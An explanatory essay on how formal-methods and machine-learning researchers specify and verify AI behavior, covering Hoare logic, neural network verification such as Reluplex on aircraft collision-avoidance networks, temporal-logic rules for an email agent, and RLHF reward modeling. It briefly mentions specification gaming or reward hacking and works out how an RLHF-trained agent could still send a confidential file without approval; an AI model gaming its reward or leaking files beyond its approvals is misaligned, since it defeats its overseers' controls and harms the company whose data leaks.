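# How formal methods and machine learning researchers differ on specifying AI behavior

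## The two communities and what each means by a specification

Formal methods and machine learning researchers both try to get computer systems to behave as people intend. Formal methods researchers describe the intended behavior in mathematics and try to prove that a system has it. Machine learning researchers build systems that learn their behavior from data, then measure how well they perform. For a long time, formal methods researchers mostly worked on processors, operating systems and flight controllers, while machine learning researchers mostly worked on image classifiers and game players. Both now work on AI systems that read text, write programs and act on a user's behalf. The two fields share much of their vocabulary, but several of the shared words mean different things in each.

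### Where formal methods came from

In June 1949 Alan Turing presented a three-page paper, *Checking a large routine*, at a conference in Cambridge. It addressed how one person could check another's program without having to take it in all at once. Turing compared this to checking a long addition, which is much easier if the total of each column has been written down. He proposed that programmers likewise write down assertions, statements about what the machine's memory holds at chosen points, so that the checker can confirm each step separately. To show that the machine eventually stops, the programmer also asserts that some quantity keeps shrinking until it does. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces the text and traces the idea through Robert Floyd's work of 1967 to the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Turing's paper had little influence at the time,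 but Bowen, in *The Impact of Alan Turing*, regards it as arguably the first paper in formal methods, a name that came into use only around the late 1970s.

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if assertion P is true before program Q runs, assertion R will be true when it finishes. He also gave rules for deriving such claims from the program's text. This approach suits programs that compute an answer and halt, but not operating systems or communication protocols, which ought to keep running. In a 1977 paper, Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always, eventually or earlier in a run of a system. Apt and Zuck (2010), in *Obituary*, trace the whole temporal approach to verification to that paper.

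Hand-written proofs were long and did not scale to large programs. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis and a colleague in France, replaced them with a search. A model checker goes through the states that a finite model of the system can reach, and if some run breaks the requirement, it returns that run as a counterexample. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recall in *Model Checking* that the first reaction was mostly confusion and disinterest. Hardware companies later began using the method routinely.

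By the end of the 2000s researchers had also proved properties of full-sized software. CompCert, which Leroy describes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, translates a large subset of the C language into machine code, and a computer has checked the proof that the translation preserves the program's behavior. seL4, an operating system kernel, has had a proof since 2009 that its C code behaves exactly as its specification prescribes. In more than 15 years of testing and use, its developers report no functional correctness defect in the some 10,000 lines of verified code.

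### Where deep learning gets its behavior

Turing also figures in the early history of machine learning. Bowen counts his 1950 paper on machine intelligence among the founding works of AI. Donald Michie, who had discussed problem solving with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center, built an early system that learned to play noughts and crosses in the 1960s. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, descends from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each adjustable number in a layered network contributed to an error. The field grew quickly after 2012, when a deep network won a large image recognition contest by a wide margin.

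A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the shape of the calculation and a *training objective*, a formula that scores the network's outputs. For a photo classifier, the formula compares the network's label for each picture with a person's label. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, computes which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats this with the next batch. No one writes a rule for what a dog looks like. The finished network is still a kind of program, but Wing points out in *Trustworthy AI* that it is, crudely, a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write.

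For a system that acts over time, the score is usually a *reward*, a number the system earns for a step or for a whole run. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, gives the standard classroom example of a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart back and forth. The controller earns one point for every step in which the pole is upright. The reward doesn't describe how to balance the pole, so the controller has to learn that in training.

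*Evaluation* means measuring a trained system on inputs or tasks that its developers kept out of training. Wing calls accuracy on such data the field's gold standard. Training is meant to produce good answers on new inputs, so a developer who measures only the training examples learns little.

### Specification, verification and validation

A *specification* states what a system should do. People write specifications in logic, as rewards, as sets of examples, or in ordinary prose. A *formal specification* uses a language with mathematical semantics, so that every behavior either meets it or does not. The *implementation* is whatever runs, whether a program, a circuit, or a trained network with the software around it. *Verification* means showing that the implementation meets the specification.

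Formal methods researchers prove statements of the form M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P", where M is the program or a mathematical model of it and P is the required property. They often add a description E of the environment and prove E, M ⊨ P, because a device driver, for example, can be correct only under assumptions about the operating system it interacts with. For learned systems, Wing proposes writing D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for assumptions about the data, including unseen data. Wing notes that the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build M, in which case it is unclear why anyone should trust them.

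Hoare's worked example is small enough to show what a proof of this kind delivers. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with a count q of the subtractions and a remainder r. Its specification is that at the end

x = r + y × q, and r < y.

Hoare proves this in twelve lines. The result covers every pair of nonnegative whole numbers the machine can represent, and checking them all would take a great many tests. But P{Q}R is a claim only about runs that finish. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, and the theorem is still true. Hoare notes that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates, and he describes the property he proved as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

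The *specification gap* is the difference between what people wrote in a specification and what they meant. Leroy gives the example of a compiler that rejects every program. By the definition used for CompCert, it counts as verified, "although useless", because it never produces wrong code. Leroy relies on ordinary testing to check whether a compiler accepts the programs people care about. In his section of *Model Checking*, Sifakis doubts that people can close the gap by writing a complete specification. He writes that software can check whether a set of requirements is consistent, but that researchers do not agree on what would make one complete, and that an exact description is "probably unattainable for non-trivial systems".

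*Validation* means checking that the specification describes what people want. The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished it from verification in 1984 with two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reprints. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* ties verification to each "shall" statement in the approved requirements, and validation to whether typical users can do what they need with the product under realistic conditions.

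Easterbrook, in *The difference between Verification and Validation* (2010), calls verification relatively objective and validation extremely subjective. He also objects to textbooks that confine validation to the start and end of a project, because requirements change along the way, partly as new software makes new things possible. In reply to a reader's comment, he attributes most software-related accidents to missing validation, meaning that the software did the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have foreseen. He gives no figures in that reply, but the seL4 developers' practice is consistent with his concern. They test even verified code to check whether the kernel's interface is the one they intended.

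*Soundness* is a property of the verifier. A sound verifier declares something proved only if it is true of the model that the verifier's users supplied. Whether the model matches the machine is a further matter, and seL4's record shows where the line falls. Over the years in which the verified code had no functional correctness defects, the developers found small defects in every class of code and assumption outside the proof: hardware behavior, the compiler, the unverified code that starts the machine. (Sifakis also uses "soundness" for the match between model and real system, so a reader of this literature has to check which is meant.)

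### The same words in two literatures

Seshia, who works on applying formal methods to learned systems, presents the divide as one of language. On one slide, "Do you speak Formal Methods?" appears opposite "Do you speak Machine Learning?", with logic and automata as examples of the first language and costs and rewards as examples of the second. A formal specification is usually Boolean. Boolean requirements are easy to combine, and existing proof tools can work with them. A reward is a quantity, which training needs because the optimizer has to determine which of two imperfect networks is better.

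Machine learning researchers often state correct behavior only through a finite set of labeled examples, whereas a logical formula covers every possible input. They do this partly out of habit and partly because they have no alternative. Seshia asks how anyone would specify "a car" for a system that has to recognize one in a photograph, and no formula is available. Easterbrook observes that climate models also lack detailed specifications and could never have them, because scientists build the models by repeated refinement, but he still finds many verification tools useful for them.

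This difference can cause misunderstandings. When a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want, machine learning researchers call it "specification gaming", or reward hacking. A verification researcher would say that the same system met its specification and that the fault lay in the validation.

The meaning of "verify" varies even more. In formal methods it normally means a proof over all inputs or all runs. NASA also accepts a test, an inspection or a demonstration as verification. In work on language models, a verifier is often a program that checks one answer, for instance by running generated code against a test suite. Sometimes it is a second network that estimates whether the answer is right. Both kinds of verifier can be very useful in training, but checking one answer gives little evidence about the next.

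As for "robust", Wing's informal version is a question about how sensitive a system's outcome is to a change in the input. The formal methods literature made one narrow form of this exact. *Local robustness* around a given input x requires that a network's answer stay the same for all inputs within a set distance of x. For a network f that outputs numbers, the requirement allows a small tolerance:

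for all x′, if |x − x′| ≤ δ then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

In formal methods, robustness often means that a network's classification stays the same for one input and its near neighbors, which a verifier can try to prove. This may not cover a rotated or darkened photograph, which can be far from the original when distance is measured pixel by pixel. Machine learning researchers often use the word more loosely and broadly, to mean that measured performance holds up on noisy, unusual or hostile inputs. A network can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Seshia also describes a simulated car with automatic braking whose image classifier made several mistakes. One was a real hazard and another was of no concern, but nobody could have told which was which from the classifier alone.

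These are differences between literatures more than between groups of people, since many researchers belong to both communities. Seshia's slides cite a 2017 result by Selsam and colleagues, who formally proved that a training procedure in machine learning software computes unbiased estimates of the true gradients. Wing writes to bring the communities together and lists tools that already verify robustness, fairness and privacy properties of learned models.

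### One requirement and four positions

Take an office agent, an AI system that reads, drafts and sends email for a company's staff. The company has this requirement:

*The agent must not send a confidential file outside the company unless a named manager has approved it.*

The email rule concerns what leaves the company and what happened beforehand, regardless of what goes on inside the language model. Seshia recommends starting with requirements of this sort. For the braking car, the requirement is to stay more than a set distance from any object, which is defined without the neural network's inputs or outputs. Verification researchers would class the email rule as a safety property, which requires that something bad never happen. An agent that sends no email satisfies it, much as Leroy's useless compiler satisfies the definition of a verified one. Someone also has to decide which files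 are confidential, whether a contractor's address is outside the company, and whether a manager who wrote "fine by me" about last week's draft has approved the current one.

Researchers and developers take four approaches to getting an agent to follow such a rule. Verification researchers would write it in temporal logic, then either prove that no run of the system breaks it or block any action that would. Many deep learning researchers would collect people's judgments of the agent's behavior and train the model to act in the ways they prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI, with its Model Spec, and Anthropic, with its constitution for Claude, describe in ordinary language how a model should behave and train the model to apply the document. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, whose authors come from both communities, calls for a mathematical model of how the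 agent's actions affect its surroundings, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the modeled effects against the specification.

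## Writing the requirement in logic and proving it

Formal methods researchers treat a learned system much as they treat a processor or a compiler. They write down what it must do, describe its environment, and look for a proof that no possible behavior breaks the requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version 2016) sets out what this would take for AI. It calls the goal verified AI, meaning systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" with respect to mathematical requirements.

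### Five obstacles to a proof

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the required property. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry identify five challenges in supplying these inputs and computing with them, and propose a principle for meeting each one.

They begin with the environment. A device driver deals with the rest of the computer through a fixed interface, so engineers can assume the environment may do anything the interface permits and still get a useful proof. City traffic has no such interface, and if the model lets other cars do anything, the verifier reports many crashes that would never happen. The proposed remedy is to work out which assumptions about traffic are enough to guarantee the requirement, then have the car check those assumptions as it drives. Designers would also collect data on real and simulated traffic to improve the model.

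Specification comes next, because nobody has a formula that defines "pedestrian". The advice is to specify how the whole car should behave instead of how its image classifier should, and to develop specification languages that return a number as well as true or false.

The learned component is also hard to model. Engineers can keep a model of an ordinary program manageable by leaving out irrelevant detail, but it is far from clear which parts of a trained network are irrelevant. Some systems also keep learning after release, so a proof may apply only to an earlier version of the network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry call for automatic ways to simplify networks, and for learners that output an explanation with each prediction.

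The remaining two challenges concern tools and design. Proof engines must handle much larger models and questions about probabilities, and generate realistic data for testing and retraining. Ideally, engineers would build a system to be correct from the start, using the specification to choose the training data and the network's structure, and would add run-time checks for whatever they could not prove beforehand.

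### The email rule as a formula

The office agent must not send a confidential file outside the company unless a named manager has approved it. In temporal logic, a first attempt at this rule is

G((send_outside ∧ confidential) → O approved).

Each name in the formula stands for a statement that is either true or false at each step of a run. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". G means "always", so what follows it must hold at every step. O means "once", so what follows it must hold now or have held at some earlier step. Here are two short runs to check against the formula.

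| Step | Good run | Bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent drafts a message | The agent drafts a message |
| 2 | The manager approves | The agent sends a confidential file outside |
| 3 | The agent sends a confidential file outside | The manager approves |

In the good run, the agent sends nothing at steps 1 and 2, so the if-then statement counts as true at both steps because its condition is false. At step 3 the agent sends the file, and the statement is true because the approval at step 2 makes "O approved" true. The formula therefore holds for the whole run. In the bad run, the agent sends the file at step 2, before any approval, so the statement is false at that step. The formula fails despite the approval at step 3, because G requires the statement to hold at every step.

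Writing the rule this way also exposes a hole in it. Once a manager has approved any file, "O approved" stays true forever, and the agent may send every confidential file the company owns. The rule should therefore mention the file:

for every file f, G((send_outside(f) ∧ confidential(f)) → (¬edited(f) S approved(f))).

The symbol ¬ means "not", and S means "since". The part after the arrow is true if a manager has approved file f and nobody has edited it since then. This settles whether last week's approval covers this week's draft, a question that is easy to overlook in ordinary English.

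A verification researcher can prove the rule without analyzing the language model. Suppose all outgoing mail goes through a small program, a gate, which stores one bit for each file. An approval sets the bit to 1 and an edit sets it back to 0. The gate blocks any confidential file whose bit is 0. In the researcher's model of the system, the language model may request any action at any step. Each file has only two states, so a model checker can test every request in both and confirm that none leads to a forbidden email. The proof holds for any language model, including one that an attacker has tricked or that the company has retrained. It assumes that no message bypasses the gate and that the records of approvals and confidential files are correct.

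Temporal logic can also express duties. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot in an office building. It must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while that room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The duties use F, "eventually", which means now or at some later step. For the email agent, one could add

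G((requested ∧ approved) → F sent)

to rule out an agent that obeys the first rule by never sending anything. This duty is harder to guarantee. No finite run can break it, because the agent might still send the message tomorrow, so a gate has no moment at which to step in. A proof would have to establish something about what the language model itself does.

### Proving a property of a network

Some requirements concern a network's own outputs, and for these researchers have to analyze the network. The usual question is whether f(x) lies in a safe set for every input x in some region. This has the same shape as Hoare's claims about programs: if the input meets a precondition, the output meets a postcondition. The difficulty comes from the network's activation functions. The most common is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

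ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU unit is *active* when it passes its input on and *inactive* when it returns zero. Consider a network with two such units, a and b:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

y = a − b

Let x₁ range from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, and let the requirement be that y never exceeds 0.2.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so a lies in [0.1, 0.5] and b in [0, 0.4]. These bounds place y between 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which is not enough to prove that y stays below 0.2.

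An exact method looks at which units are active. Over this region the inputs to both units are never negative, so neither ReLU changes anything and the verifier can drop them both:

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) = 0.1.

The output is 0.1 for every input in the region, and the requirement holds with room to spare.

Interval arithmetic is sound, since every output the network can produce lies within its bounds. If the requirement had been that y stay below 0.6, interval arithmetic would have proved it. It is also *incomplete*, because it cannot prove some true requirements. The bounds are loose because the upper bound combines the largest a with the smallest b, and no single input produces both, since both units depend on the same difference x₁ − x₂. A *complete* method always proves or disproves the requirement if it has enough time.

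That time can be very long. Let x₂ range up to 0.5 instead of 0.3, so that x₁ − x₂ can be negative. Two units have four combinations of active and inactive, and the verifier now has to consider each of them:

- If both are inactive, y is 0.
- If only a is active, y equals x₁ − x₂, which in this case lies between 0 and 0.1.
- If both are active, y is 0.1.
- b cannot be active while a is inactive, because b's input is always the smaller one.

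So y lies between 0 and 0.1. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

Between the two extremes, a verifier can cut the input region into pieces and compute quick bounds on each. In the original example, halving the range of both inputs gives four boxes, and interval arithmetic bounds y by [−0.1, 0.3] in each. Halving again gives sixteen boxes and bounds of [0, 0.2], which are just tight enough to prove the requirement. But the same cuts on five inputs give 1,024 boxes, and cutting this way is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. Current tools therefore also split on whether a unit is active, and they use better bounds. Many write each bound as a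 linear formula in the inputs instead of a number, which lets terms like x₁ − x₂ cancel. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on this combination, running on graphics processors.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with values that may violate some of the inequalities and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs these violations too. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. It also tightens the bounds on each unit,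 which often shows that a unit can only be active or only inactive. The researchers found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the same idea to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

A user gives Reluplex the negation of the requirement, and Reluplex searches for an input that satisfies the negation. If no such input exists, the requirement holds. Any input that Reluplex finds is a counterexample.

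The researchers tried it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the distance, direction and heading of an approaching aircraft (the intruder), along with both aircraft's speeds, to give one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers.

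Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for the networks, since a network could give a wrong answer for an input that lies between any two tested ones. They checked ten properties, and the table lists the seven they describe in plain words. The network gives each piece of advice a score, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

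| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
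| The same (second version) | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

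Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each for one network, in 5.5 to 50 hours. It answered eight easier questions about two of the networks in at most 93 seconds each. The best general-purpose solver answered only three of the eight, with a limit of four hours per question.

The counterexamples are as informative as the proofs. The one for "weak left" was a real mistake, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to the second property arose because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the property they had written. A verifier can therefore help with validation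 too, provided that someone checks whether the counterexample matters.

A small limitation of these proofs is that Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers to save time, and the researchers say their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

Questions that took hours or days in 2017, or that Reluplex could not settle at all, now take at most two minutes. The organizers of VNN-COMP 2025 used the same ten properties as one of their benchmarks, which made 186 questions, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools answered all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47. One of the three, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor.

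### When nobody can write the formula

The aircraft properties were easy to state because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A pedestrian detector takes in images, and a pedestrian is as hard to define in a formula as Seshia's car. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020) call the formal verification of perception "uncharted" because researchers cannot formally describe the possible inputs and so lack properties to verify.

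One is to move the requirement from the component to the system. "When the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem", Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry write. For a car with automatic braking, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula

G(car moving → dist(car, object) > Δ),

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula belongs to signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time. This logic can also give a run a score, which for a moving car is the smallest margin by which it kept its distance. A run with a margin of three meters is better than one with a margin of ten centimeters, though both satisfy the formula. That gives an optimizer something to work with, and it narrows the gap between Boolean requirements and rewards.

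Someone still has to connect the system's requirement to the network. In ordinary software, engineers would divide the requirement into smaller ones, prove one for each component and combine the proofs, but here they can't write the classifier's requirement. Seshia describes a workaround for the braking car. Researchers first replace the network with a much simpler function and find the situations in which a wrong classification would lead to a collision. Then they search for images from those situations that the real network gets wrong. This shows where to look for dangerous mistakes, but the car may still be unsafe if the search finds nothing. Seshia, Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not provide a specification for the network.

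The email rule has a similar weak point. The gate can observe exactly which messages go out, but whether a document is confidential is a judgment about its contents. If people label the files, the proof depends on their labels being correct, and if a network does it, the network has the same problem as the pedestrian detector.

Researchers can also keep the requirement on the network but choose one that needs no definition of a pedestrian. They usually choose local robustness, which requires only a labeled photograph and a distance. Katz and colleagues tested it around five inputs for one of the aircraft networks. Around one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 but four hours for a distance of 0.1. Researchers disagree about whether local robustness captures much of what people want, and Seshia, Desai and colleagues themselves say it is not enough.

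They also list requirements closer to what users care about. One, for a network that decides on loans, is *monotonicity*, which means that if two applicants differ only in income and the network would approve the poorer one, it should approve the richer one too. Another is *semantic robustness*, which measures distance between scenes instead of between images. A scene is a list of facts, such as the position of each car and the time of day, that a rendering program turns into an image. Similar scenes should get similar answers, even if their pixels differ greatly. CAMUS likewise proposes building specifications with driving simulators. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 joins an image generator to the network under test, so the verifier works with five inputs (the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers for the surroundings) instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only images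 that the generator can produce.

The newest approach is to let a program write the specification. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) does this for neural networks inside computer systems, such as those that choose the picture quality for streamed video. Experts currently write such requirements by hand and tend to cover only part of the input space. AutoSpec uses labeled examples to train a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes whose examples have similar labels. Each box becomes a requirement that the output for any input in that box lie within a given range. The generated requirements had F1 scores up to 53% higher than those written by people. F1 combines how often the requirements agree with held-out data and how much of that data they cover.

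AutoSpec also attaches a statistical guarantee to each requirement. With N examples, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97% guarantees about 96.45%. This is weaker than it looks. An example counts as an error only if it falls inside the box and has the wrong label, yet the error rate is a share of all the examples. A box that contains 1% of them would score at least 99% even if it were wrong every time. The formula also assumes that someone fixed the requirement before seeing the data, whereas AutoSpec derives its requirements from the same examples. And a specification that summarizes past labels repeats whatever mistakes the labelers made. It is useful for finding odd behavior in a network, but people still have to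 decide whether it describes what they want.

### What the approach covers in 2026

Proof is strongest when the requirement concerns ordinary software around a model, as with the email gate. Researchers can then use methods that already work for operating systems and compilers, and the size of the model doesn't matter.

The VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks show fairly well what the tools can prove about the networks themselves. They cover aircraft advice, power grids, database components, malware detection and the remaining life of aircraft parts. One set of problems comes close to the whole-system proofs that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry want. Each problem combines a controller, the physics of the machine it controls and a safety requirement in a single network. The verifier has to show that the requirement holds in every state within set bounds, and that a machine in a safe state stays in one. The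 competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved six of the twelve problems and refuted the other six. The machines are simple, each with a state described by two to six numbers.

Image classifiers are harder to verify. On a benchmark of two networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 local robustness questions. The tool's developers had proposed this benchmark and removed the easy cases. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. The benchmark designed around transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, uses two tiny image classifiers, each with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

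One language benchmark concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines when a user asks, and medical chatbots that should not give harmful advice. Its designers took sentences that a filter should recognize, such as ways of asking "are you a robot?", and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box around the variations of each sentence, and a verifier had to prove that the filter, a type of classifier, recognizes every point in the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases in under 20 seconds each, and in 647 of them it found a point that the filter got wrong. The proofs cover a filter with about 4,000 parameters, but not the chatbot behind it or paraphrases that fall outside the boxes.

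In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. They found persistent difficulties with large models, linking verification to training, and real-world trials, and they list large language models among topics for future research. So for an agent built on a large language model, verification researchers can prove rules about which actions the surrounding software will carry out. They cannot yet prove that the model will choose good actions within those rules, and they have no formula to prove for most of what people want from such an agent.

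## Learning the requirement from human judgments

People can often recognize good behavior that they cannot define. Nobody has a formula for a helpful email, but most office workers can read two drafts and say which is better. Deep learning researchers collect many such judgments, train one network to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward for training another.

### The backflip and the research program

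*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but they can't easily show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. They can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, adds the safety argument that using a simple stand-in for a complex goal "can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior".

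The best-known result is a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip about 900 times, which took less than an hour. Meanwhile, one network learned to predict their choices, and a second learned to move the robot in ways that the first scored highly.

A backflip has no official score, so the researchers could only judge it by watching. To measure how well the method worked, they also tested it on tasks that have a score, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents performed nearly as well on simulated robot tasks as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, most agents improved substantially, but the one playing Q\*bert never got past the first level.

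When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases a research program on this method. The program assumes that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Some results are still hard to judge. A user would have to read all of a fantasy novel to evaluate it, so the paper suggests first training simpler agents to help the user by summarizing the plot and checking the prose. The paper calls this recursive reward modeling and leaves open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate.

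The program separates what an agent should achieve, which the *reward model* learns from people, from how to achieve it, which the agent learns by trial and error. In formal methods terms, the reward model is a specification, but an unusual one. It consists of a neural network's parameters, so nobody can read it to find out what it requires. Developers can, however, test it separately from the agent by comparing its scores with new human judgments.

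### RLHF step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that continued text but often failed to follow instructions. They called the result InstructGPT, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Before the reinforcement learning, hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers.

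Next, a team of about 40 contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of roughly 33,000 prompts.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the prediction is 50%. A difference of 1.1 gives 75%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 2.1 and 1.0 give the same prediction as scores of 102.1 and 101.0.

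For each comparison, the training program computes a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave the answer the labeler chose. If the model scores A 1.1 higher than B, the loss is 0.29 when the labeler chose A and 1.39 when the labeler chose B. The program adjusts the network to lower the average loss. If labelers prefer A in three out of four such cases, the average is lowest when A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The score difference therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them.

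In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The goal is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

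where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the model in training gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favors answers that the old one rarely gave. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

For a given prompt, the best possible trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

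π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the office agent has no approval for a confidential file. The starting model asks the manager four times in five and sends the file once in five, and the reward model scores asking 1.1 points higher. The ideal trained model would still send the file about once in 37 times with β = 0.5, and about once in 240,000 times with β = 0.1. The probability is above zero for every positive β, whereas the mail gate in the verification researchers' design blocks the message every time. A small β also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model wrongly scored sending 1.1 points higher, the model with β = 0.1 would almost always send the file.

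### The email rule as comparison data

A developer who wanted to teach the email rule this way would show labelers a situation, the record of approvals and two possible actions. Four comparisons might look like this:

| Situation | Action A | Action B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client wants a confidential price list, and nobody has approved it | Send it | Ask the manager | B |
| The manager approved this version an hour ago | Send it | Ask the manager again | A |
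| The manager approved the list last week, and a colleague has since edited it | Send it | Ask about the new version | B |
| A client wants a public brochure | Send it | Refuse | A |

The second and fourth comparisons discourage an agent from protecting files by never sending anything. Labelers can also judge questions that must be settled before the temporal-logic formula can be applied, such as whether "fine by me" counts as approval or whether a draft without a label is confidential. A model trained on their judgments may then handle phrasings that no labeler saw. InstructGPT could follow some instructions in languages other than English, although its training data contained very few such instructions.

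But the four comparisons fit several rules. In the second case the approval is recent and the file is unchanged, while in the third the approval is old and the file has changed. A network could learn that approvals expire after a day or that edits cancel them, and either rule would predict all four choices. To distinguish the two rules, the developer would need another comparison with an old approval and an unchanged file. The formula from the verification approach specifies what ends an approval because its author had to decide.

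Comparisons also set no threshold for acceptable behavior. If both actions leak the file, the labeler can only choose the more polite one, and the reward model learns to score that action higher. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the model's predictions of which action the labeler will prefer, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

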